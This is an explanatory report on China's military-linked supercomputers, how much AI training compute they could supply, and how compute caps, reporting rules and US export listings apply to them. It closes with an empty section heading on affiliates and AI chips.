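# China's military-run supercomputers and controls on AI computing power

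## Computing power, AI training and the three kinds of control

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, designs several of China's best-known supercomputers, the Tianhe series. The machines are meant mainly for scientific simulation, but their operators can also try to train AI models on them. Governments and researchers have come to treat computing power, or "compute", as the easiest part of AI development to regulate.

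Suppose China agrees, in a treaty or by its own law, that nobody in China will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Its cloud companies register their data centres and declare their largest training runs. But one computer belongs to a military university under the Central Military Commission, the Party and state body that commands the People's Liberation Army. Does the limit cover that computer, and how would anyone outside find out if the university broke it? The answers depend partly on who operates the computer, since a machine that a military university designed may be housed in a civilian centre and managed by civilians. They also depend on how well the computer can train models and what kind of control the treaty or law uses.

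### Simulation machines and AI clusters

A supercomputer is made of thousands of processors wired together to work on one problem. Engineers measure its speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) it performs each second. For decades national laboratories and universities built these machines to simulate physical processes, such as how atoms interact. Cloud companies have since built very large systems for AI, but most of them do not enter the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers (Telegraph India, 2026). LineShine, in Shenzhen, topped the June 2026 list but came fourth on a test closer to AI work.

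Much of the gap between simulation and AI performance comes from precision, the number of bits a computer uses for each number. Simulation mostly needs 64 bits (FP64), because a rounding error in one step carries into millions of later ones. Neural networks work with less exact arithmetic, so developers mostly train them at 16 bits (FP16 and similar formats) or fewer. Shorter numbers take less memory and need far less circuitry to multiply. Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and about 67 trillion at 64. The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to training speed. A better unit is the H100-equivalent, which is a machine's peak 16-bit speed divided by that of one H100.

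A processor can also reach its peak speed only if data arrives fast enough. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can fetch data from its memory. An H100 fetches about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it must perform roughly 300 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its 16-bit circuits busy. The large matrix multiplications in training can reach that ratio because the processor uses each block of parameters on many pieces of text at once, but many of the smaller steps between them cannot. A processor with slower memory spends more of the training run waiting for data.

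Training a large AI model also requires fast links between chips, because the model has to be spread across many of them. Common training methods store about 16 bytes for each parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which covers the parameter itself, the correction to be applied to it and some running averages. A model with 100 billion parameters fills 1.6 trillion bytes, the whole memory of twenty 80-gigabyte H100s, before it processes any text. The chips have to exchange partial results throughout every training step. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest training runs as "extremely communication-intensive". Simulation machines tend to be better suited to AI training in networking than in precision, because big simulations also need fast networks.

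Engineers sum up all these losses in one figure, utilisation: the share of a machine's theoretical peak that a real training run achieves.

### Counting the computation in a training run

For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), a simple rule gives the training compute:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, N is the number in use.

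The rule gives 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, for a small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation, which is fairly good in practice, a single H100 would finish in about three and a half days. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens needs about 10^25 FLOP, which would take one H100 around 800 years and 20,000 H100s about two weeks. Sastry and colleagues mention an Amazon system of that size and put its power draw above 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking.

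Rules can limit either a computer's speed or the total compute used. The total equals peak speed times utilisation times running time, so a machine with a tenth of the speed takes ten times as long to reach the same total. An operator with a slow computer and no commercial deadline could in principle cross a threshold that seems too high for the machine, if it stays reliable for that long and nobody else needs it.

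### Why regulators chose compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They contrast it with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy at almost no cost. Their argument is mostly about commercial AI clusters, and some parts of it apply better than others to a military supercomputer.

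Detection relies on the size of large AI clusters, which hold tens of thousands of chips, draw up to dozens of megawatts and fill buildings that can cover several football fields. The paper concedes that a determined builder could, at extra cost, put a site underground or inside another industrial plant. It also concedes that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, so finding the building does not show what runs in it. The second problem is the serious one for a supercomputer at a known university, because people who know its location may still not know whether it is simulating airflow or training a language model.

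Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting the power or the network. A government can therefore restrict cloud customers' access to chips through cloud companies, which can turn customers away. When the military holds the chips, it controls access itself.

Compute is easier to quantify. Inspectors can count chips, and chips have measurable specifications: operations per second, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, and the bandwidth of the connections between chips. An outsider who knows which processor a machine uses and how many are installed can calculate an upper limit on its performance, even without knowing what it is used for.

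Chinese machines differ most from the paper's account in how their chips are supplied. According to the paper, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the 2020 contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on which TSMC depends, and Nvidia held more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. The paper acknowledges that this could change, citing the 7-nanometre chip that Huawei put in its phones. LineShine uses processors designed in China but contains no advanced AI chips, probably because the tools for making them remain under US export controls, according to Telegraph India. The concentrated supply chain therefore still limits what a Chinese state machine can contain, but foreign suppliers' customer lists would not reveal every processor in it.

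Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to leave non-AI compute unregulated, to protect privacy and ordinary science. This matters for military computers because a simulation supercomputer counts as non-AI compute until somebody trains a model on it, so an exemption by type of machine could let through the training runs that regulators want to control. Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute controls will miss dangerous systems that need little compute, such as specialised AI for military use. Controls on large training runs address large general-purpose models and do little to restrict a small targeting or signal-processing model.

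### The thresholds in current law

Two training-compute thresholds recur in legislation, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses the lower one. Under the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk and brings extra duties. The Commission can move the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The count is cumulative, so a developer gains nothing by splitting one long run into several shorter ones. According to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

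The higher number entered US policy with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. One part of the order, in the text that the Federal Register (2023) printed, told the Commerce Department to draft rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models. Until the department set its own criteria, a model counted if it met two conditions together:

- its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
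- the training ran on a cluster in a single data centre, with links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

That peak is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would need 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A machine a tenth as fast would need more than nine months, and its model would have fallen outside the interim definition however much compute went into it. Sastry and colleagues note that the order sets a much lower threshold elsewhere, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Far smaller machines could train such models.

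President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Under its June 2026 successor, developers instead submit models for review voluntarily, and agencies decide which models qualify by testing their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

State laws have kept this threshold. California's act of September 2025, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which states have little power to regulate. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold, according to the law firm Davis Polk. So does the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill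 introduced in July 2026 that one of its sponsors was still rewriting in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

None of these texts forbids a training run or governs what a Chinese military body does with its own computer. Training above the thresholds brings duties to assess, publish or report. For Chinese military machines, 10^25 and 10^26 serve as points of comparison, showing the scale at which lawmakers elsewhere have decided that a model deserves attention.

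### Caps, reporting and hardware-based monitoring

A compute cap is a law or treaty that forbids using more than a set amount of compute in one training run, or holding more than a set amount at one site. A cap on training runs leaves a fast machine free to do other work, but someone has to know what the machine is doing. A cap on sites is easier to check, by counting chips, but it would also restrict a simulation centre that never trains a model. Both require a body that can order the operator to stop and enforce the order, and a regulator with that authority over companies may not have it over an army.

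Compute reporting requires operators to declare large computing sites or large training runs to an authority. The 2023 order required companies to report the existence and location of large clusters and the total computing power in each. Sastry and colleagues would also have cloud providers report customers who use large amounts of compute. The authority needs a source other than the operator to know that a site exists. Otherwise, when it receives no report, it cannot tell whether the operator has hidden a site or has none. Their paper points out that the reports would also be an attractive target for spies, and a military operator would raise that objection more readily than most.

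Hardware-based monitoring uses devices or functions in chips, networks or buildings to record or prove what a computer is doing, so it relies less on the operator's word. One building block is attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement of its identity or the software it runs. A developer could keep signed logs of its workloads and show them to inspectors later. Other proposals restrict the hardware itself. In one, chips communicate at full speed only within a pre-authorised group and very slowly with anything outside it, so that nobody can link enough of them for a large training run. In another, chips stop working unless a regulator receives proof that their use is legitimate.

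All of this needs a device that both sides trust. The inspector has to believe that the operator has not altered it, and the operator has to believe that it reveals only the agreed fact. If the computer is also used for weapons research, the operator may be harder to convince than the inspector. Sastry and colleagues suggest that network traffic, a cruder signal, can separate training from the everyday use of a finished model, because a cluster serving customers constantly exchanges data with the internet while a training cluster usually reads from local storage. But a large simulation also reads from local storage, so an inspector would learn little from this test at a supercomputing centre.

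The paper calls enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", and companies have since adopted more modest measures. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. This check can show that a chip has moved, but not what it computes, and it does not apply to other companies' processors.

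## What makes a Chinese supercomputer military-run

A treaty that covers "military computers" has to define the term. An army can be involved with a computer in at least five ways: it can design, own, operate or use the machine, or supply its chips. Press reports often don't distinguish between these roles.

Each relation brings different powers. A designer decides what the hardware can do but may have little to do with it after delivery. An owner can sell the machine or hand it to a new operator. The operator creates user accounts, decides whose jobs run first and can stop a running job. A user submits jobs and gets the results, much as a company rents time from a cloud provider. A chip supplier affects how large the machine can grow and whether anyone can repair it.

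For controls on AI training, what matters most is who operates a supercomputer, because the operator would have to obey a cap, file a report or let an inspector in. A supercomputer is therefore military-run if a military body operates it or commands the people who do. Other military ties to a machine are still useful evidence. An army that designed a machine and regularly uses it is more likely to help run it than one that only supplied some processors.

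### NUDT and the Tianhe line

NUDT was building supercomputers long before Tianhe. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping, then a vice-premier, assigned the university to build China's first, and a team under Ci Yungui finished it in 1983. General Zhang Aiping named it Yinhe, or "Galaxy". Yinhe-1 performed more than 100 million operations a second. Yinhe-2 reached about a billion in 1992, and China's weather service used it for medium-range forecasts, an early civilian use of NUDT's machines. Yinhe-3 followed in 1997 at about 13 billion.

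NUDT is itself a military body under the Central Military Commission, so any computer its staff operate on its own campus is military-run. MDWiki's *National University of Defense Technology*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, traces this chain of command to February 1953, when the Commission took direct charge of NUDT's predecessor, the Academy of Military Engineering.

Most of the Tianhe supercomputers that made the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) famous were installed outside the university. On its English website, NUDT claims Tianhe-1 (2009) and Tianhe-1A (2010) as its own work, alongside its research on satellite navigation and magnetic levitation. Tianhe-1A was the first Chinese computer to lead the TOP500. NUDT designed both machines but installed them in national supercomputing centres, which sell or allocate computing time to universities, companies and government departments.

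### Who runs the Tianhe centres

The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which won state approval in May 2009, was the first of these centres and has the most mixed governance. A council directs it. According to the centre's own description from about 2010, the council's members came from NUDT, departments of the Tianjin Economic-Technological Development Area, and the committee that administers the surrounding district, Binhai New Area. The centre's plans covered commercial and military interests. Its operators ran oil exploration and aircraft simulations on Tianhe-1A and offered computing time to foreign clients.

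Military operation is hardest to rule out at the Tianjin centre, because NUDT had representatives on its council in 2010 and the list of members does not show what powers they had. If they appointed the director and reserved machine time for the university, NUDT would have come close to operating the centre, but it would have been a partner in a civilian institution if they only attended two meetings a year and voted with the district officials on the budget. The membership may also have changed since 2010.

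Hunan University, a civilian institution, manages and operates the national supercomputing centre in Changsha, which received its own version of Tianhe-1A. NUDT, which designed the machine, is also in Changsha, a few kilometres away, so it is risky to identify a Tianhe computer's operator by city. In November 2024, Tianhe computers in Tianjin and Changsha led the two Green Graph 500 lists, which rank machines by energy efficiency on network-analysis problems. "Tianhe, Changsha" could refer to a computer at NUDT or one at the civilian centre.

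Tianhe-2 presumably went from a military operator to a civilian one. NUDT built it with Inspur, a Chinese server company that made the circuit boards. The 863 Program, a state fund for high technology, paid for it along with the governments of Guangdong province and Guangzhou city. NUDT first assembled and tested the machine in Changsha, where it took first place in the TOP500 of June 2013. The world's fastest supercomputer was therefore presumably military-run for those months, before it moved to the National Supercomputer Center in Guangzhou, where it has had a civilian operator.

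The clearest sign that NUDT had handed over Tianhe-2 came in 2015, when Sun Yat-sen University, a civilian university in Guangzhou, was planning with the city and district authorities to double the machine's capacity. If NUDT had still been running Tianhe-2, one would expect it to have led the expansion. The plan collapsed when the US government refused Intel a licence to export the processors.

The refusal also increased the military's role in the machine. NUDT designed a replacement accelerator, the Matrix-2000, for the upgraded version, Tianhe-2A. The American computer scientist Jack Dongarra (2016), who helps to compile the TOP500, listed the upgrade as an NUDT project based on Chinese chips. NUDT had already supplied the operating system, the network between nodes and the processors in the front-end computers that users log in through, and after the upgrade it also supplied much of the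 computing power. The Guangzhou centre still operated the machine, but it now relied on a military university for parts and probably for repairs.

Much less is public about the newer systems. Chinese institutions have submitted few large machines to the TOP500 since 2022, and it is unclear whether Tianhe-3 and Tianhe Xingyi are the same machine. The Guangzhou centre unveiled Tianhe Xingyi in December 2023. Its name suggests that NUDT designed it, and its location suggests that a civilian body operates it, but the evidence on both points is weaker than for Tianhe-2.

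### Sunway and the institute in Wuxi

Sunway, China's other famous supercomputer line, has a different designer and a better-documented operator. Sunway TaihuLight led the TOP500 from June 2016. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* credits the machine to the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC), which had also designed its predecessor, Sunway BlueLight. According to Dongarra's slides, the processor came from the Shanghai High Performance IC Design Center.

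The military connection is the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, in Wuxi. Wikipedia's *Jiangnan Computing Lab* names the institute as TaihuLight's developer and identifies it as the 56th Research Institute of the PLA's Cyberspace Force. This fits TOP500's account if NRCPC is another name for the institute or a branch of it. That is plausible, but it needs better evidence than an encyclopedia article.

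If the identification is right, the institute's chain of command is short. *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes how the PLA broke up its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and information units. The Cyberspace Force took over the work of one of the old force's departments and now answers directly to the Central Military Commission. The designer of TaihuLight would then be a military research institute in a branch that handles cyber operations, closer to the PLA's daily work than a university is.

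The institute does not appear to operate TaihuLight. Dongarra's slides name the host as Wuxi's national supercomputing centre, which Tsinghua University runs jointly with the city and provincial governments. Other accounts name Tsinghua, one of China's leading civilian universities, as the sole operator. The centre's director at the launch, Yang Guangwen, is a Tsinghua computer scientist. The money came from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the province and the city. Like Tianhe-2, TaihuLight is reportedly a military design with a civilian host, although the evidence about TaihuLight's designer is weaker.

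It is less clear who runs its successor. Scientific papers since 2021 refer to a "New Sunway" system, and press accounts to an exascale machine (about 10^18 operations a second) called OceanLight. Glenn Lockwood, in his reference notes *Sunway TaihuLight*, suggests that the Wuxi centre upgraded TaihuLight into New Sunway in 2021. But he adds that this would have meant replacing every processor and increasing the number of nodes 2.6 times, so the two may be separate systems. TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi* still lists the original at rank 30 in November 2026, which favours two machines. However, the ranking depends on what centres submit, and an entry can stay on the list after the hardware has been replaced. If there is a second machine, its operator could be the Wuxi centre, another national centre or the institute that designed it.

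### LineShine and its chief designer

LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that led the June 2026 TOP500 list, has no declared military participant. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, Dongarra (2026) says that the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and a company, Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center Co. Ltd, designed and built it "with partners". Development began in 2023. The centre, which houses the machine, opened as a civilian facility with approval from the Ministry of Science and Technology in 2009. An earlier computer there, Nebulae, came second in the TOP500 in 2010.

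The report does not name the partners, and it identifies the processor as the LX2 but notes that the manufacturer is not stated. A military institute could therefore have been a partner or the manufacturer without contradicting any public information about LineShine.

The chief designer, Lu Yutong, has a link to NUDT through her earlier work on Tianhe. In 2014 she co-wrote the journal article that introduced Tianhe-2 with Liao Xiangke, who led its design at NUDT, and two others. A year later she co-wrote a description of the Tianhe network. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) describes her as a professor at the university and the director of both the Shenzhen and Guangzhou centres. It doesn't mention her work on Tianhe, so it doesn't show whether she held a military rank or still works with her former colleagues.

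Lu's career shows how knowledge of large machines moved from NUDT to civilian centres, and it makes some continuing contact likely. It does not make LineShine military-run, because a former NUDT engineer who directs a civilian centre answers to that centre's superiors, and the public evidence places both of Lu's centres on the civilian side. Still, one person with a background in military computing directs two of the country's most important supercomputing sites. Analysts who classified Chinese machines by their designers' careers would probably have to count nearly all of them as military.

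### Evidence of military users

The most detailed press account of a military supercomputer is The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021). It describes a machine outside the national centres, in a secretive facility in southwest China, that simulates the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The facility belongs to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC). A PLA major general runs CARDC, according to the excerpt of the article reproduced by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021). The newspaper relied on public documents and on former officials and analysts, many of them anonymous.

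CARDC's processors came from Phytium, a Chinese company that designed them with American software and had them made in Taiwan. Phytium is the English name of FeiTeng, a processor family that began at NUDT, and The Washington Post reported that the company does not publicise its connections to the PLA's research arms. This is a good reason not to assume that a Chinese chip sold by a commercial company is civilian. For the same reason, the evidence on LineShine has a real gap, because the maker of its processor is unnamed.

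A second report on hypersonics is Stephen Chen's *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons*, in the *South China Morning Post*. Ye Youda, a scientist at the state aerodynamics laboratory in Mianyang, had complained in a Chinese journal that his project's supercomputer was only a tenth as fast as its American counterpart. The article carries a photograph of Tianhe-2, but the text does not name the machine Ye used, so it does not link Tianhe-2 to hypersonic weapons. The article does show that weapons researchers wanted more computing power than they had. The national centres were an obvious place to look for it.

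There is less public evidence of use in nuclear weapons research. The main claim comes from the US Commerce Department, which said in an export listing that it believed the Tianhe machines were being used in nuclear explosive work. The officials may have had intelligence, but readers cannot check how they reached that conclusion. Even if the claim is correct, it does not show that the military runs the machines, because a civilian-run centre can run simulations for a weapons laboratory.

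In February 2026, an anonymous account called FlamingChina offered to sell more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data that it said came from the Tianjin centre. It linked the files to NUDT and to the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which makes military aircraft. Isaac Yee reported in CNN's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that the samples appeared to include documents marked "secret" and renderings of bombs and missiles. Several specialists thought the samples were genuine, but CNN could not verify where they came from. BGR's *China Just Allegedly Suffered The Biggest Hack In The Country's History* adds that the Chinese government has not acknowledged a breach.

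The files are therefore too uncertain to show who uses the Tianjin centre, or for what. But in Yee's article, CNN itself also describes the centre as a hub with more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. That description fits the military interests in the centre's founding plans. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, told CNN that most of those clients would have little reason to maintain their own supercomputer. Sharing is cheaper, including for an army unit that needs a large machine for only a few weeks a year.

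### The five relations, machine by machine

The table asks whether a military body has each relation to each machine. "Unknown" means that the public evidence does not settle the question.

| Machine | Designs it | Owns it | Operates it | Uses it | Supplies its chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A, Tianjin | Yes. The National University of Defense Technology claims it as its own work | Unknown. State money from the 863 Program; legal owner unclear | Unclear. A civilian centre, but with NUDT on its council around 2010 | Probably. Yee reports defence agencies among the centre's clients, without naming a machine | In small part. Intel and Nvidia chips did the main work; NUDT's processors ran support tasks |
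| Tianhe-2, Guangzhou | Yes. NUDT, with Inspur | Unknown. Central, provincial and city governments paid | No, after the move from Changsha. The Guangzhou centre operates it | Possibly. NUDT named government security among its purposes | Yes, since the upgrade. NUDT's Matrix-2000 works beside Intel processors |
| Newer Tianhe systems | Probably. The name points to NUDT | Unknown | Unknown overall. Tianhe Xingyi stands at the civilian Guangzhou centre | Unknown | Probably. NUDT made the earlier accelerator |
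| Sunway TaihuLight, Wuxi | Reportedly. Wikipedia names a PLA institute; TOP500 names NRCPC | Unknown. The ministry, province and city invested | No. Dongarra names a team from Tsinghua, Wuxi and Jiangsu | Unknown. The declared uses are civilian | Unknown. A Shanghai design centre made the processor; its military ties are unclear |
| Sunway successor | Probably the same designers | Unknown | Unknown. Lockwood is unsure whether it is a separate machine | Unknown | Unknown. The processor is a later Sunway model |
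| LineShine, Shenzhen | No sign of it. Dongarra names the centre and a company, with unnamed partners | Unknown | No sign of it. It stands at a civilian centre that Lu directs | Unknown. The published projects are civilian | Unknown. The manufacturer is not public |

The ownership column is the weakest because its evidence shows who paid for a machine, which may not be who owns it. In China, several levels of government often fund one project, and a ministry, a city company or the centre itself may hold title to the hardware. For most purposes this gap matters little, because a city that owns a supercomputer but has no access to its job queue cannot tell an inspector what the machine has run.

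The published record of how these machines are used favours civilian work because civilian scientists publish. Researchers submitted 14 entries based on LineShine for the Gordon Bell prizes, the main awards in high-performance computing, but a weapons laboratory using the same machine would have no reason to enter. Dongarra describes applications from earthquake simulation to drug discovery. One simulates the airflow around an entire aircraft, a method that works equally well for military aircraft.

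No machine in the table has a firm "yes" under operation, although military design is certain or likely in five of the six rows. A rule that covered only military-run computers would miss most of the machines people mean by "China's military supercomputers". Extending it to every military-designed computer would bring in civilian centres where most of the work may be climate models and chemistry.

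### Three hard cases

The first case is a civilian centre with a military-designed machine, such as Guangzhou with Tianhe-2. Under the definition, the centre is civilian. Whether that holds depends on who approves new accounts, who can cancel a running job, and who appoints the director. If civilians do all three, the centre is civilian regardless of who designed the machine.

That answer is weakest on maintenance. Engineers who repair the network or the accelerators often need administrator rights, which let them see other users' jobs and perhaps start new ones. If those engineers come from NUDT, a military body has some of the operator's powers without formally being the operator. There is no public evidence that NUDT's staff have used such access to run their own work in Guangzhou. An agreement could address the risk by counting anyone with administrator rights as part of the operation,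 so that the centre would have to disclose who has them. The Tianjin centre, which has NUDT on its council, would face the most questions under that rule.

A shared machine with a closed military partition, meaning a group of nodes that administrators reserve for military users, is harder to classify. Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 both use Slurm, a common program for scheduling jobs, and administrators can create or remove a partition in Slurm just by changing its settings. If the military users are ordinary customers whose jobs civilian staff can see and stop, the army uses the machine but does not operate it. If the army brings its own administrators and storage and locks the civilian staff out, that part of the machine is military-run while the rest stays civilian.

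Applying the definition to the military partition alone stops working when the partition's size changes. Tianhe-2 has 16,000 nodes, so a military partition of 4,000 nodes running for a year provides the same computation as the whole machine running for three months. In the second case, an inspector who visited during the other nine months would find no military partition. The definition therefore has to depend on who controls jobs and machine time, because a label fixed to the building would soon be out of date. There is no firm public evidence of a closed military partition on any machine in the table, but one would be easy to create and hard to see from outside.

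Conversely, if a treaty exempted military computers, a host government could use a small closed section like this to justify declaring the entire machine military and keeping inspectors out. It would have less reason to try if the definition of a military computer covered only the part under military control.

The remaining case is a computer inside a PLA base that no outsider has described. It would meet the definition, since a machine that soldiers operate on a military site is military-run whoever made the chips, but its row in the table would be blank. The row for CARDC's machine would also be blank if former officials and analysts had not talked to reporters, and its name, size and speed are still missing from the accounts above.

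The number of such machines has to be inferred. Cary's point about shared centres suggests that most military users do not need their own. The exceptions would be units with constant demand or with work too secret to send to a centre that also serves thousands of outside clients. These might include a large AI project, as well as weapons design and codebreaking, which clearly fit. If the reports of a theft from Tianjin are accurate, the PLA has another reason to move its sensitive work onto its own machines.

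## What US export listings control and what they leave alone

Many of the bodies in the previous section are on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports of specified goods need a licence. Being listed does not prove that a body is military-run, because the department has listed civilian centres and private companies as well as PLA institutes. An entry restricts potential suppliers but does not govern what the listed body does with its computers.

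### Whom an entry binds

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) explained that one round of listings placed the duty on the supplier. No company, American or foreign, may send a listed body anything covered by US export rules without a licence, even through resale inside China. If Intel ships a processor to NUDT without a licence, Intel breaks the law. The listing does not require NUDT to declare its computers, admit visitors or stop a computing job. NUDT would need a licence only if it became a supplier, for instance by passing American parts to another listed body.

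The standard of proof for adding a body to the Entity List is modest. A committee of officials from several departments decides by majority vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), a notice from the Commerce Department's export-control office. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the body has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Removing an entry takes a unanimous vote. The published notices give the committee's conclusions but omit most of the facts behind them.

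Each entry also has a licence review policy. Under case-by-case review the outcome is open. Under a presumption of denial, officials will normally refuse.

### The listed supercomputing bodies

The 2015 notice named four Chinese bodies. The bureau added five in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) and seven in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021).

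| Date | Bodies added | Stated grounds | Licence review |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT; the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | NUDT built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with US processors and boards; officials believed the machines served nuclear explosive work | Case by case |
| June 2019 | Sugon; Higon; Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit; Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Sugon had acknowledged military users of its computers; the institute's mission is to support military modernisation; the other three are tied to Sugon by ownership | Presumption of denial, extended to NUDT at the same time |
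| April 2021 | The centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center; Sunway Microelectronics; Phytium | Buying US goods for activities that support military actors, military modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |

Only two of these sixteen organisations, NUDT and the Jiangnan Institute, are plainly military. Seven are national supercomputing centres, and the rest are companies and a chip design centre.

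The grounds for the 2021 listings are the vaguest. The bureau applied one sentence to all seven bodies and joined its three charges with "and/or", so it is unclear whether the Shenzhen centre was listed for weapons work, for having an army customer or for something weaker. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was no more specific in the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities* (2021), where she argued that supercomputing is vital to perhaps almost all modern weapons. The entry shows that US officials suspected a military connection in Shenzhen, but it is not evidence that the PLA runs the centre.

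The notices are more useful on the Jiangnan Institute. In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security described it as owned by the 56th Research Institute of the PLA's General Staff. The label was out of date, since the PLA had already abolished its General Staff Department, but the claim comes from a government rather than an encyclopedia. *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, credits the institute with the core chips of Sunway TaihuLight. Dongarra had credited the Shanghai design centre, which the 2021 notice also lists as "Shenwei Micro" (Shenwei is the Chinese name for Sunway). Both attributions can be right if the centre works with the institute. It now seems more likely that the military designed TaihuLight than it did from Wikipedia alone, though who operates the machine is a separate question.

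The 2021 notice also lists "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as another name for the Shenzhen centre. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026), relaying the Chinese news agency Xinhua, identifies this centre as LineShine's builder. The centre had therefore been on the list for about two years when development began in 2023, and it could expect to be refused any American part.

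Listing by name is weak against aliases. After 2015 NUDT bought goods as "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that the first notice had not included. The alias is mostly part of the university's Chinese name in Latin letters (*guofang keji* means defence technology), so an exporter who searched only for the English name could have missed it.

### The 2022 rule on supercomputers

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control that applies to machines, whoever owns or runs them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (100 × 10^15 FLOP/s) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The volume limit presumably separates a supercomputer from scattered ordinary servers.

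A supplier needs a licence if it knows that certain chips, computers or related goods will go into such a supercomputer in China, or will help to design, operate or repair one. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial, except for some users with headquarters in the United States or allied countries. The usual exemption for spare parts does not apply, so replacing a failed component in an existing machine can require a licence. The rule covers civilian supercomputers, such as a weather service's, as well as the PLA's.

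The rule also covers goods made outside the United States. Many supercomputer parts rely on American technology but come from foreign factories, and the bureau judged that ordinary export controls would miss them. A foreign-made chip now falls under US law if the supplier knows it is for a Chinese supercomputer and it was made with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment derives from such technology. The bureau extended a similar provision to 28 listed Chinese bodies, including all sixteen in the table. This closed a gap in the controls on Phytium, because the Taiwanese manufacturer of its processors would now need a US licence.

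*China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer* (Maruccia, 2026) gives LineShine's theoretical peak as 2.736 exaflops, or 2,736 petaflops, about 27 times the definition's 64-bit threshold of 100 petaflops. The definition also sets a volume of 41,600 cubic feet. If the processors are spread evenly, a part of LineShine that size would fall below 100 petaflops only if the whole machine filled more than 1.14 million cubic feet, or about 32,000 cubic metres. At a height of two metres, roughly that of a server cabinet, the machine would have to cover some 16,000 square metres, more than two football pitches. LineShine almost certainly qualifies, because a computer that depends on short, fast links is unlikely to be so spread out. The rule could be read as requiring the whole machine to fit within 41,600 cubic feet, but that reading would exempt the largest supercomputers.

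The definition fits AI less well. About 1,500 H100s in one hall would count as a supercomputer based on their 64-bit speed, but chips with little 64-bit or 32-bit capacity could provide far more 16-bit speed for training before reaching either threshold.

Even if a supercomputer clearly meets the definition, the rule binds only suppliers whose goods fall under US law. If Chinese firms made every part of LineShine without American technology, nobody needed a licence. The rule could cover a Chinese factory that used American machinery, but to enforce it, US officials would have to find out and then penalise a firm inside China.

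### Affiliates and AI chips in late 2026

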